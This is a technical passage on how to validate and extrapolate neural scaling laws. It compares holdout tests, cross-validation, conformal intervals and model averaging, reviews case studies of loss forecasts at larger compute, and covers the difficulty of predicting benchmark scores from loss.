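In a largest-run holdout, the team sorts its runs by compute, sets aside the largest, fits the formula to the rest and predicts the losses of the runs it set aside. Like the forecast, the test extrapolates from smaller runs to larger ones. Zhao recommends such tests, and judges a scaling law by how well it predicts left-out runs of the size that the team has to make decisions about. Forecasters who extend trends over time similarly fit the data up to one date and score the fit on later data.

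The four-point example shows how the tests differ. The runs are at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with no noise, and the target is x = 1,000,000. Random cross-validation mostly leaves out runs like the one at x = 10, while a largest-run holdout leaves out the run at x = 1,000. The table gives the size of each miss in nats.

| Formula | Run at x = 10 left out | Run at x = 1,000 left out | Forecast at x = 10⁶ from all four runs |
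|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in z | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.48 |
| Power law, no floor | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Quadratic in z | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| Cubic in z | no unique fit | no unique fit | 0.92 |
| Power law with a floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quadratic's error is 0.06 inside the range, three times as much one step beyond it, and 1.37 at the real target. The power law with a floor recovers the left-out loss exactly each time. The cubic can't be tested either way, because it has four constants and three runs are too few to determine them. When no run can be spared to test a formula, its fit is the only evidence for it.

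The quadratic's misses on the second and last runs are about equally strong evidence against it, even though the last miss is three times as large. If the losses had noise of 0.02 nats, the expected gap from noise alone would also be three times as large for the last run, and both misses would be about 1.9 standard deviations. Holding out the last run gives a more realistic idea of the size of the error, but both tests use the same four losses, so only a new run can add information. The two curves with floors of 2 and 1.8 differ by at most 1.4% at the four runs, but by 2.7% at x = 10,000 and 4.6% at x = 100,000, so an expensive fifth run could separate curves that the first four could not.

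A holdout is also slightly harder than a real forecast over the same distance, because it leaves one of the most informative runs out of the fit. If the runs have noise with standard deviation s, a straight line fitted to the first three predicts the next step with a standard deviation of 1.5s. A line fitted to all four runs predicts the step after them with a standard deviation of 1.2s.

*Skaling* ran both kinds of test on the same formulas. It held out random runs inside the grid, then the largest models, then the longest training runs, and finally a few runs with both larger models and longer training.

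| Average error | Random runs inside the grid | Larger models | More data | Larger in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer's runs: Chinchilla's formula | 0.77% | 1.48% | 1.98% | 2.46% |
| Farseer's runs: Skaling's formula | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.88% | 2.31% |
| Meta's runs: Chinchilla's formula | 0.81% | 0.83% | 1.44% | 5.17% |
| Meta's runs: Skaling's formula | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.58% | 0.70% |

On randomly chosen runs, Skaling's formula had about half the error of Chinchilla's in Farseer's grid and 40% of the error in Meta's. On the runs that were larger in both respects, its advantage almost vanished in Farseer's grid and grew to more than sevenfold in Meta's, and neither change could have been predicted from the random test.

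The team reported R² only for the random runs. This was sensible because R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the losses being predicted, and a few large runs often have nearly the same loss. For example, if three held-out runs have losses of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, and a formula predicts each of them 0.02 too high, every prediction is within 1% of the true loss, but R² is −5. Percentage error avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much the losses vary.

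*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested a formula for training on repeated text. It fitted the formula to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million, up to 20 times larger than any in the fit. The typical error rose from about 5% in-sample to 8% on the larger models. The paper concludes that the law transfers cleanly across an order of magnitude in model size. The increase is modest for that distance, but an 8% error in loss is large when candidate formulas often differ by only 1% or 2%. The paper separately compared nine candidate forms for one part of the formula by leave-one-out error, so that comparison mostly tested interpolation.

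### Nine sets of runs, four tests

Bryant and Liu give the most direct comparison of the tests. They scored their saturating formula and five earlier ones on nine sets of runs. They trained four sets themselves, on recognizing digits, classifying photographs, simulating flow through a porous material and writing simple stories. The other five came from published language-model studies and had 35 to 400 points each.

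Every formula got an in-sample score, a five-fold cross-validation score and two extrapolation scores. For one extrapolation test, they held out roughly the tenth of the points that used the most compute. For the other, they held out the points with the largest datasets, which made up 8% to 20% of the points in their own four sets. They never split runs with the same dataset size between the fit and the test. All the scores are root-mean-square gaps between the logarithms of predicted and actual loss, so a score of 0.01 means an error of about 1%.

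The table shows three of the nine sets. Muennighoff's formula extends Chinchilla's to repeated text by counting each repeat as less new data than the one before.

| Runs | Formula | In-sample | Five-fold | Most expensive runs | Largest datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Chinchilla | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
| TinyStories | Muennighoff | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| TinyStories | Farseer | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.127 | 0.062 |
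| TinyStories | Saturating | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.056 |
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Farseer | Muennighoff | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Farseer | Farseer | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Farseer | Saturating | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Chinchilla | Chinchilla | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Chinchilla | Muennighoff | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
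| Chinchilla | Farseer | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Chinchilla | Saturating | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

On TinyStories, the story-writing models, the saturating formula has the lowest error of the four formulas both in-sample and in five-fold cross-validation, but the highest on the largest runs. When Bryant and Liu refitted the formulas to 200 random resamples of the smaller runs, the saturating formula predicted the largest runs better than Muennighoff's formula only 6% of the time. Farseer's formula has more than three times the saturating formula's in-sample error, but predicts the largest runs better.

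How the runs were spread out probably explains much of Farseer's improvement. The smallest TinyStories dataset had 10,000 tokens, and some models went through it 5,000 times, whereas the longest runs used the largest dataset and repeated it about five times. Farseer's formula assumes that a network sees each token once. It fits the heavily repeated runs badly, and these count towards the in-sample error but have little bearing on the runs that used the most compute.

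On Farseer's own runs, Chinchilla's formula has an error of 0.009 both in-sample and in the five-fold test, so the test shows no overfitting. Its error on the most expensive runs is 0.022, about two and a half times as large. The ranking of the four formulas stays the same, however, so the in-sample error would have been enough to choose among them.

Among the six formulas, the saturating one had the lowest in-sample error on all nine sets of runs and the lowest error in 16 of the 18 extrapolation tests. In those 16, its error was typically two-thirds of the best competitor's. A team that chose by five-fold error would have picked the formula that extrapolated best in only 10 to 12 tests, depending on how it broke a tie on Farseer's runs, compared with 16 if it chose by in-sample error. The five-fold test picked Muennighoff's formula on the Chinchilla runs and Farseer's on the set of 35 points,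 but the saturating formula extrapolated better in both cases. On the Chinchilla runs, the saturating formula's error ranged from 0.005 to 0.090 across the five folds, so its poor average came from an unstable fit to some random subsets.

Bryant and Liu put little weight on their in-sample wins, noting that a formula with three extra constants will almost automatically fit its data better. But extra constants can't fully explain the wins, since Farseer's formula has nine constants to their eight and often fits worse. A formula with a suitable shape tends both to fit and to extrapolate well, so in-sample error is often a reasonable guide. TinyStories was an exception, and nothing in the in-sample scores showed this.

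In their tests of altered versions of the formula, in-sample and five-fold scores sometimes barely differed between versions that extrapolated very differently. One version leaves out the part that caps the loss at the level of random guessing. On digit recognition, it scored 0.128 both in-sample and in five-fold cross-validation, against 0.130 for the full formula (lower is better). On the most expensive runs, the full formula was clearly better, at 0.127 against 0.173. On the largest datasets, it was clearly worse, at 0.137 against 0.097. Because two extrapolation tests on the same runs can favour different formulas, a team should hold out the runs that are largest in whatever it plans to scale up.

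### Intervals from ordered cuts

A holdout can also supply error bars, since a conformal interval gets its width from the errors on left-out runs. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that the error on the new run is like a random draw from the errors already recorded. If the team recorded its errors by random cross-validation, they would be interpolation errors, and the interval for a larger run would be too narrow. Bryant and Liu therefore make the cuts in order:

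1. Sort the runs by the quantity to be extrapolated, such as compute.
2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40% and predict every run above the cut.
3. Record each error, as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss.
4. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85%.
5. Pool all the errors and find the values that cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

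Suppose the two values are −0.02 and 0.04, which means the formula has tended to predict losses that are too high. For a new run with a predicted loss of 2.00, the 90% interval goes from 2.00 × e^(−0.04) to 2.00 × e^(0.02), or from 1.92 to 2.04. The interval extends further below the prediction than above it, which partly corrects for this tendency.

The intervals were wider on TinyStories, where all the formulas predicted poorly, than on the Chinchilla runs. A team that saw only the saturating formula's in-sample error would have had no warning of this greater uncertainty.

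The exchangeability assumption is still only approximately true. Ten cuts through 245 runs give about 920 errors, but many come from the same runs, and a run near the top appears ten times. The errors also cover different extrapolation distances. The first cut predicts the largest runs from the smallest 40%, and the last cut predicts them from runs that extend to just below them. An interval built from this mixture may be too wide for a run slightly larger than the existing ones and too narrow for a run 300 times larger.

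### Limits of holdouts

Large runs are scarce, so a holdout may contain only a handful of them. Only 13 of the 51 papers that *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. In the published set with 35 points, Bryant and Liu held out four, and their formula's error on those four ranged from 0.005 to 0.091 depending on which resample they fitted it to. They draw no conclusions from narrow margins on that set.

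Tests on the seven largest Farseer runs have given conflicting results. These runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest of the 400 smaller ones. Bryant and Liu fitted the formulas to all 400 and found that Farseer's formula and their own predicted the seven losses closely, while Chinchilla's predictions were too high. *Skaling* fitted to 302 of the smaller runs and found almost the same error for Farseer's formula (2.43%) and Chinchilla's (2.46%). Farseer's error also varied a great deal from one refit to another. Because the ranking depends so much on which runs are fitted, it is weak evidence of which formula is better in general.

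Held-out runs that were used to choose a formula also no longer give a fair estimate of its error. Suppose a team scores 16 equally good formulas on the same held-out runs, and chance shifts each score independently by about 20%. The best of the 16 will then look about 35% better than it really is. In practice the effect is smaller, because scoring every formula on the same runs means that chance affects their scores in partly the same way, but the winner's score is still too good. The remedy is to divide the runs into three groups: one to fit the constants, one to choose the formula and one to score the choice.

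After the test, teams normally refit the chosen formula to all their runs, which makes sense because the largest runs are the most informative. But this means they forecast with a curve they haven't tested. In the four-point example, the quadratic fitted to the first three runs predicts a loss of 4.49 at x = 1,000,000, and the quadratic fitted to all four predicts 3.43.

The most serious limit of the largest-run holdout is that it tests formulas only ten times beyond the fitted runs, while the forecast goes a thousand times beyond them. Among the three wrong formulas that could be tested in the example, the holdout favours the quadratic, which misses by 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the power law without a floor. At the real target, the quadratic's miss is nearly twice as large as the power law's. Adding a fifth run at x = 10,000 and predicting it from the other four would not have changed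 the choice, since the quadratic misses that run by 0.22 and the power law by 0.29. The order reverses only at about x = 100,000, where the quadratic misses by 0.66 and the power law by 0.51.

A holdout test can cover as large a jump in compute as the forecast only if the team fits its curve to a small part of its range. Farseer's runs span a factor of about 2,600 in compute, one of the widest ranges available. To test a 300-fold jump, a team would have to fit the formula to the smallest runs, spanning a factor of less than nine, and ignore everything in between. Delphi's fitted runs spanned a factor of 100, so no holdout among them could have tested Marin's 333-fold jump, and Marin had to train the large model to check the forecast.

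Distance matters most for the floor, because the held-out runs may be too small to reveal it. On Farseer's runs, the *Skaling* formula predicts held-out losses better than Chinchilla's, but its fitted floor is 0.03, compared with 0.45 for Chinchilla's. The team does not believe the floor is near zero. As in the two-curve example, the floor and the rate of decline can compensate for each other, and none of the runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off. Both formulas can therefore predict held-out losses well, even though the difference between their floors would matter a great deal in a longer forecast.

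No test on the old runs can detect a shift in the curve caused by changing the training recipe for the next run. When the recipe stays the same, Zhao and Ren recommend testing the curve on held-out scales, repeating runs from different random starting points, and checking the errors for trends that suggest a changing slope or floor.

### Averaging over several forms

If no test can reliably pick the right formula, a team can keep several and average their forecasts. In the four-point example, the forecasts of the straight line, the power law without a floor, the quadratic and the cubic average 1.63 at x = 1,000,000, which is 0.44 below the true loss of 2.06. The average is closer than any of the four forecasts alone because the quadratic's is too high and the others are too low.

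Such cancellation is partly luck. At x = 10⁹, the same average misses by 1.32 nats, slightly more than the power law without a floor, which misses by 1.22. An average never misses by more than its members do on average, which is 3.9 nats at x = 10⁹. Averaging therefore protects a team from picking the worst formula, though it sometimes does worse than the best one.

The spread between the four formulas' predictions also shows roughly how much a forecast depends on the choice of formula. At x = 32, in the middle of the fitted runs, the predictions lie between 2.84 and 3.03. At x = 1,000,000, they lie between 0.59 and 3.43, a range about 15 times as wide. The spread grows as the team forecasts further from the fitted runs, but the in-sample errors stay the same.

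A common alternative to equal weights gives more weight to formulas that fit better, with each weight proportional to e^(−AIC/2). This has the same weakness as in-sample scores. With an assumed noise level of 0.05 nats, the quadratic gets about two-thirds of the weight and the cubic nearly all the rest, so the weighted average forecast is 2.68. At 0.01 nats, the cubic gets more than 99% of the weight, and the average is almost the same as the cubic's own forecast of 1.14.

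Bayesian methods extend the idea from a short list of formulas to a whole population of curves. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the curves considered possible, then gives more weight to the curves that agree with the measured losses. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* does this with a neural network trained on artificial curves drawn from the prior. Given the first part of a real curve, the network estimates a distribution for the rest. One reason for this approach is that the usual sampling methods, applied to existing formulas, struggle with curves where performance temporarily worsens as scale increases.

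The result still depends on which curves the prior contains. Mohr and van Rijn think a very large class, such as the curves a big enough neural network can produce, implicitly gets around this problem. But a larger class also contains more wrong curves that fit the data. In the four-point example, adding the true form, the power law with a floor, to the weighted average improves the forecast from 2.68 to 2.39 at the 0.05 noise level. The forecast is still 0.33 too high because the quadratic fits the four runs nearly as well as the true form and keeps more than a third of the weight.

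## How far predictions of loss have held at larger compute

Several teams have tested forecasts of loss on runs much larger than those used to fit them. One forecast was almost exact at 333 times the fitted compute, but another was clearly wrong at ten times.

A small percentage error in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% takes about 70% more compute, and lowering it by 0.2% takes about 11% more. A team can still use a forecast that is 1% off to estimate roughly what a run will achieve, but not to choose between two designs whose losses differ by 1%.

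*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (Hog, Mallik and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to small models that predict missing labels in tables of data. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, Google DeepMind, 2024) extrapolated the loss of two recipes for training language models. The table compares these results with those for Delphi, the jet models of Uslu and colleagues, and Zhao and Ren's test on the public Pythia models. A minus sign means the forecast loss was too low.

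| Forecast | Fitted runs (operations) | Distance beyond them | Error in loss | Curve fitted before the large runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ | 333× | within 0.2% | Yes, and registered |
| Jet models | 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5× to 113× | −0.7% to +0.3% | Yes |
| Tabular models, synthetic tables | up to 10¹⁶ | 10× | −0.1% | Yes |
| Tabular models, real tables | up to 10¹⁶ | 10× | −6.5% | Yes |
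| Xiao's Blue recipe | up to 4 × 10¹⁹ | about 8× | leaves the curve | No |
| Xiao's Red recipe | up to 4 × 10¹⁹ | about 25× | leaves the curve | No |
| Pythia, power law without a floor | five smaller models | up to 12 billion parameters | −0.50 nats | No |

How far a forecast extrapolates affects its accuracy but doesn't alone explain which forecasts failed, since Delphi's went furthest and was among the most accurate. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models and found that estimates were generally most accurate when they came from models of similar size. Results also varied so much between random starting points that training several small models was sometimes more useful than training one large one. On the web page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, readers can drop the largest runs from the fit. This makes the predictions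 for 10²¹ and 10²² operations worse, and dropping many more runs makes the fit collapse.

### Delphi

Marin designed the Delphi runs for extrapolation. A single recipe turns any compute budget into a complete plan for a model, including its size and training settings. All the runs use the same network design and the same mix of web text, code and mathematics. The team left runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations out of the fit so it could compare the curve with results at about 3, 33 and 333 times the compute of the largest fitted run. It repeated some of these held-out runs from different random starting points. The registered forecast was for 10²³ operations, where the model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, based on figures in Marin's *About Delphi*.

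Delphi used the same recipe throughout, but the recipe lowers the learning rate as training gets longer, in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.3. For the largest run, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its value in a reference run of 2.5 billion tokens. The optimizer also holds each weight matrix at a fixed overall size. This makes weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights during training, unnecessary, so the team had one less setting to adjust as models grew.

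Marin describes the forecast as using 300 times less compute than the run it predicted. That ratio matches the largest fitted run alone. The whole grid of fitted runs used more compute, so the reduction was smaller.

Marin's next forecast was for a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and its training also took 10²³ operations. The team predicted a loss of 2.252 before the run, and the actual loss was lower, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the gap at less than 1%, so the actual loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

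The old Delphi curve would have predicted this model's loss poorly, because a better recipe can make a scaling law obsolete just as a worse one can. Hall gives the new recipe a theoretical speed-up of 6.7 times over Delphi's. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, 6.7 times more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 3%, roughly 15 times the error of the Delphi forecast.

### Jet models

Uslu and colleagues fitted Chinchilla's formula to 136 small runs and then trained five larger models.

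| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5× | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10× | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19× | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37× | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113× | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The errors don't grow as the forecast extrapolates further, and the largest is on the nearest run. But the loss hardly changes between runs, which makes any percentage error look small. From the smallest model to the largest, the measured loss fell by 0.028 and the predicted loss by 0.024, so the predicted improvement was within about 13% of the measured one.

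The extrapolation was also shorter than the 113-fold increase in compute suggests. All five models processed three billion jets and the fitted runs at most one billion, so the formula had to extrapolate only threefold in data. Its data term is the same for all five models and makes up about 0.735 of the 0.757 loss predicted for the largest. The rest of the extra compute came from larger models, and the formula's size term shrinks from 0.047 to 0.023 as the models grow.

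The forecast could succeed without a well-determined floor because it reached only that short distance in data. The fitted data term has no floor. A second term with a floor of 0.2, the top of the range that Uslu and colleagues found, can be given the same height and slope at 60 million jets. The two then differ by only 0.006 at three billion jets, but by almost 0.03 at a trillion.

The five models were also far from the best division of compute between model size and data. The fitted formula gives a best size of 100,000 parameters or fewer for the whole collection of jets, and the smallest of the five had 16 million. This did little harm because the formula has separate terms for model size and data, and the fitted runs varied both. A curve with compute as its only input, however, works only if the larger runs divide their compute by the same rule as the smaller ones, as Delphi's did.

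For Pythia, the floor mattered much more. Zhao and Ren fitted curves to five smaller models and predicted the loss of the three largest (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters) on a set of passages called LAMBADA. A power law without a floor had an average error of 22%. Adding a floor cut that to 6%, or to 10% for the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text.

A floor can also make up most of a forecast that nobody has tested. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted a power law with a constant floor to the losses of models that generate driving videos. The fit gave a loss of 0.0880 for a model with 447 million parameters, close to the measured 0.0886. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the final formula gives about 0.075, and the floor accounts for four-fifths of that. The paper's largest model had 1.1 billion parameters, and none of its runs reached a loss close to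 the floor.

### Tabular models

Hog and colleagues trained models to predict the labels of unlabeled rows in a table from the labeled rows. They trained the models only on randomly generated synthetic tables and tested them on new synthetic tables and real datasets. After training 6,075 models with compute budgets from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations, they fitted a power law with a floor to the best result at each budget. They then trained 45 more models at 10¹⁷ operations, choosing settings that continued the trends in the earlier runs.

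| Measure | In-sample R² | Forecast at 10¹⁷ | Best result at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on synthetic tables | 0.997 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Loss on real tables | 0.986 | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| ROC AUC on real tables | 0.991 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

(ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.)

The forecast that failed does not stand out in the R² column. The loss on real tables was 0.020 higher than predicted, although the forecast went only ten times beyond the fitted runs. On synthetic tables, which came from the same kind of generator as the training data, the forecast missed by 0.001. Extra training on synthetic tables reliably makes a model better at synthetic tables, but the share of the gain that carries over to real tables can change with scale.

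On the real datasets, ROC AUC was better than forecast and loss was worse. This may be because ROC AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, while loss also penalizes overconfident probabilities. Larger models could rank cases better and still give poorly calibrated probabilities.

Limited tuning at larger budgets may also have contributed to the gap. The team trained 4,050 models at 10¹³ operations but only 86 at 10¹⁶ and 45 at 10¹⁷, so the best result at a small budget came from a much wider search. But results from the same 45 models matched the synthetic forecast almost exactly, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

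Picking the best model at each budget adds another bias, because some models win by luck. To measure this, Hog and colleagues chose the best models on a random subset of their 21 real datasets, then scored them on a dataset outside the subset. The gap between the two scores fell to the size of the curve's fitting error once the subset had 8 datasets for loss and 20 for ROC AUC. With fewer datasets, a curve can fit the chosen results closely and still overestimate performance, because those results are too good.

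The study also compared formulas on a harder curve. For models trained on the widest range of table sizes, ROC AUC at first stayed flat as compute grew, then rose sharply, then improved slowly. The team fitted several formulas to 19 points on this curve. They also backtested each formula by fitting it up to a series of compute limits and scoring its predictions beyond them.

| Form | Constants | In-sample RMSE | Average backtest error | Largest excess over the limit for all models |
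|---|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 4 | 0.0140 | 0.024 | +0.008 |
| Power law with a logistic deficit | 6 | 0.0048 | 0.004 | +0.030 |
| Sum of two logistic curves | 7 | 0.0038 | 0.008 | −0.002 |

(A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at both ends.)

The sum of two logistics had the lowest in-sample error but twice the backtest error of the runner-up. Hog and colleagues kept it because of the check in the last column. These models are a subset of all the models in the study, so their best score at any budget can't exceed the best score overall. When extended to 10¹⁹ operations, the power law with a deficit rose above the curve for all models by as much as 0.030, while the sum of two logistics stayed just below it. The check is sensible but not conclusive, because the curve for all models is itself an extrapolation past 10¹⁷.

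### Two recipes that changed places

Xiao's experiment shows how a forecast can go wrong even when the data stay the same and every run follows the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The Red recipe was a baseline with a carefully fitted learning rate. The Blue recipe used a different activation function with a wider hidden layer, four times the weight decay, and a step that rescales the gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. Blue had lower loss than Red on small models.

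For each recipe, Blue and Red, Xiao fitted a power law with a floor to five models, the largest trained with 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Blue's loss deviated from its curve at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations and Red's at about 10²¹, which Xiao counts as failing a 10-fold and a 30-fold extrapolation. According to the fitted curves, Red would overtake Blue at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ operations, but it did so at 2 to 3 × 10²⁰. For any budget between the actual and predicted crossings, a team that trusted the curves would have picked the worse recipe.

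Xiao could not find the cause, and noted that OpenAI had reported accurate extrapolations over much longer distances for GPT-4. A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Xiao trained models of increasing width, the size of the internal vector that represents each token, under two rules for the learning rate. One kept the rate constant and the other made it inversely proportional to width. Up to a width of 1,024, the two gave nearly the same loss. Beyond that, the constant rate gave a higher loss, and the gap grew with width. Curves fitted to the smaller models would have been almost identical, and no test on those models could have picked the better rule.

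With the constant learning rate, training at first became unstable at a width of 3,072, causing a visible jump in the loss curve. Adding a normalization step inside the attention layers made the curve smooth again, but the learning rate was still too high for the wide models. This fault grows with model size, so a team that fits only small models never sees it. Kaplan and colleagues' tuning faults, by contrast, had mostly affected the smallest models and faded with size.

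Weight decay caused a similar reversal in Xiao's tests. A constant weight decay did better on small models but worse on large ones, where it shrank the weights too much.

### Repeated data and other changes of regime

Suppose a team has one trillion distinct tokens and fits Chinchilla's formula to runs of at most 100 billion tokens, so no run repeats any text. It then plans to train a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, or ten passes through the text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the predicted loss is 1.83 nats if repeated tokens reduce loss as much as new ones, as in the formula, and 1.91 if they don't reduce it at all.

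Both assumptions give exactly the same predictions for every run the team has, so the team can't use those runs to choose between them. It can find out only by training some models on repeated text, which takes little compute with small models and a small sample of its data.

*InfoLaw* (2026) found a related failure in language models trained on mixtures of better and worse text. It fitted a conventional power law to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and extended it to 7 billion. The curve predicted too low a loss, and the error grew with compute. A formula that also accounts for data quality and repetition, fitted over the same range of model sizes, stayed close to the measured losses. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), by contrast, Chinchilla's formula predicted too high a loss for the largest held-out models, which had about a billion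 parameters.

The jet forecast held despite a change of this kind. None of the fitted runs made a full pass through the billion jets, while the five large models made about 2.8 passes. If the later passes had taught the models nothing, the fitted formula would give the largest model a loss of about 0.80, well above the measured 0.758. Repeated jets therefore lowered the recorded loss nearly as much as new ones would have. But Uslu and colleagues recorded the loss on the training batches, which after the first pass included jets the model had already seen, so memorization could have lowered it. The team also raised the batch size from 512 to 16,384 without obvious harm. The fitted runs could not have shown in advance that either change would work.

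*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* instead included data repetition in both its formula and the runs used to fit it. Its held-out models made up to 64 passes through their data. The 8% error on those larger models was well above the errors for Delphi and the jet models, but the test involved extrapolating to a new size and a new regime at once.

A recipe can even change partway through a run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of that model's final score on Paloma, a standard benchmark. Hall reported in early September that the run was following its predictions. According to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), by the time the run finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, the team had changed the data mix more than once and lengthened the context, the text the model sees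 at a time, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Each change can move the loss by itself, because some text is easier to predict and a longer context gives the model more information. Unless the forecast allowed for these changes, the final score tests their effects as well as the curve.

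## From predicted loss to predicted test scores

Marin predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but loss does not measure how many maths problems a model can solve. The model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the GSM8K scores of the smaller Delphi models, including those trained with 10²² operations. The curve's prediction for the largest model was about 12 points too low.

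To forecast a score, a team needs a second curve that links the score either to the loss or directly to compute. This curve has its own functional form and constants, so the problem of choosing between well-fitting curves arises again. Scores are also harder to extrapolate than losses because they are bounded between chance level and 100%.

### Why the same loss can go with different scores

Most of the tokens used to compute a loss have little to do with any particular test. Two models can have the same loss even if one is better at arithmetic and the other at sports trivia.

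Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the error that remains in predicted scores when the loss is known exactly. For each of 66 tasks, they fitted a logistic curve from average loss to score, using public models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. When they applied the curves to the true loss of new runs, the predicted scores were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was about four times as large on models from other families as on repeats of the original runs with a new random seed. Their figures imply that the logistic curve picked the better of two model configurations only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

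Their own method, a neural network that takes as input the loss on individual tokens and the scores from the first fifth of a run, cut the average error to 1.99 points. A version given only the early scores beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten tests they list separately. That comparison somewhat favours the networks, because the logistic curve used no scores from the new run.

The link between loss and test scores is weaker still for models that developers have trained further after the initial text prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text. The rank correlation with scores on six hard tests averaged 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the models were instead ranked by how well they predicted the steps of solutions written by stronger models,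 the correlation rose to 0.81. The choice of text matters even for models without this further training. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed losses on more than 200 sets of text to predict 14 test scores accurately.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 0.40 but one of the wrong ones 0.45, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did.

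### An S-curve seen in pieces

Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly are proportional to its training compute C:

accuracy / (1 − accuracy) = C / 10²²

Accuracy follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute and passes 50% at 10²² operations. Three teams each train three models whose scores lie on this curve, and they want to forecast the score at 10²³ operations, where the true value is 90.9%.

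| Compute of the three runs | Scores | Apparent trend | Forecast at 10²³ if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1.0% | flat | 2.3% |
| 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² | 1.0%, 9.1%, 50% | explosive | 275% |
| 3.2 × 10²¹, 10²², 3.2 × 10²² | 24%, 50%, 76% | linear | 102% |

(The first and last forecasts extend a straight line, and the middle one repeats the last growth factor, 5.5.)

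Two of these forecasts are impossible, so those teams would notice that something was wrong, and fitting a sigmoid instead would give them the right answer. The team with the flat scores wouldn't see an obvious error, and fitting a sigmoid wouldn't settle its forecast. A sigmoid that levels off at 50% instead of 100%, with its midpoint at 5 × 10²¹, gives 0.98% for the team's largest model, where the true curve gives 0.99%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 1% by about 0.3 points, so the team couldn't tell the two curves apart with any realistic test. At 10²³, the sigmoid that levels off at 50% gives 47.6%, while the true curve gives 90.9%.

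Scores often stay near zero and then rise quickly, even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8 and 60% when p is 0.95.

Many forecasters therefore extrapolate a quantity that changes more smoothly than the score, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and then convert it into a score. Marin forecast Delphi's scores this way because accuracy stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, while the probabilities were already improving. The sigmoid used for the conversion came from other developers' models, so the forecast assumes that probability and score are related in the same way for Delphi as for models with different data and training recipes. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest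 that this assumption is risky.

### Forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

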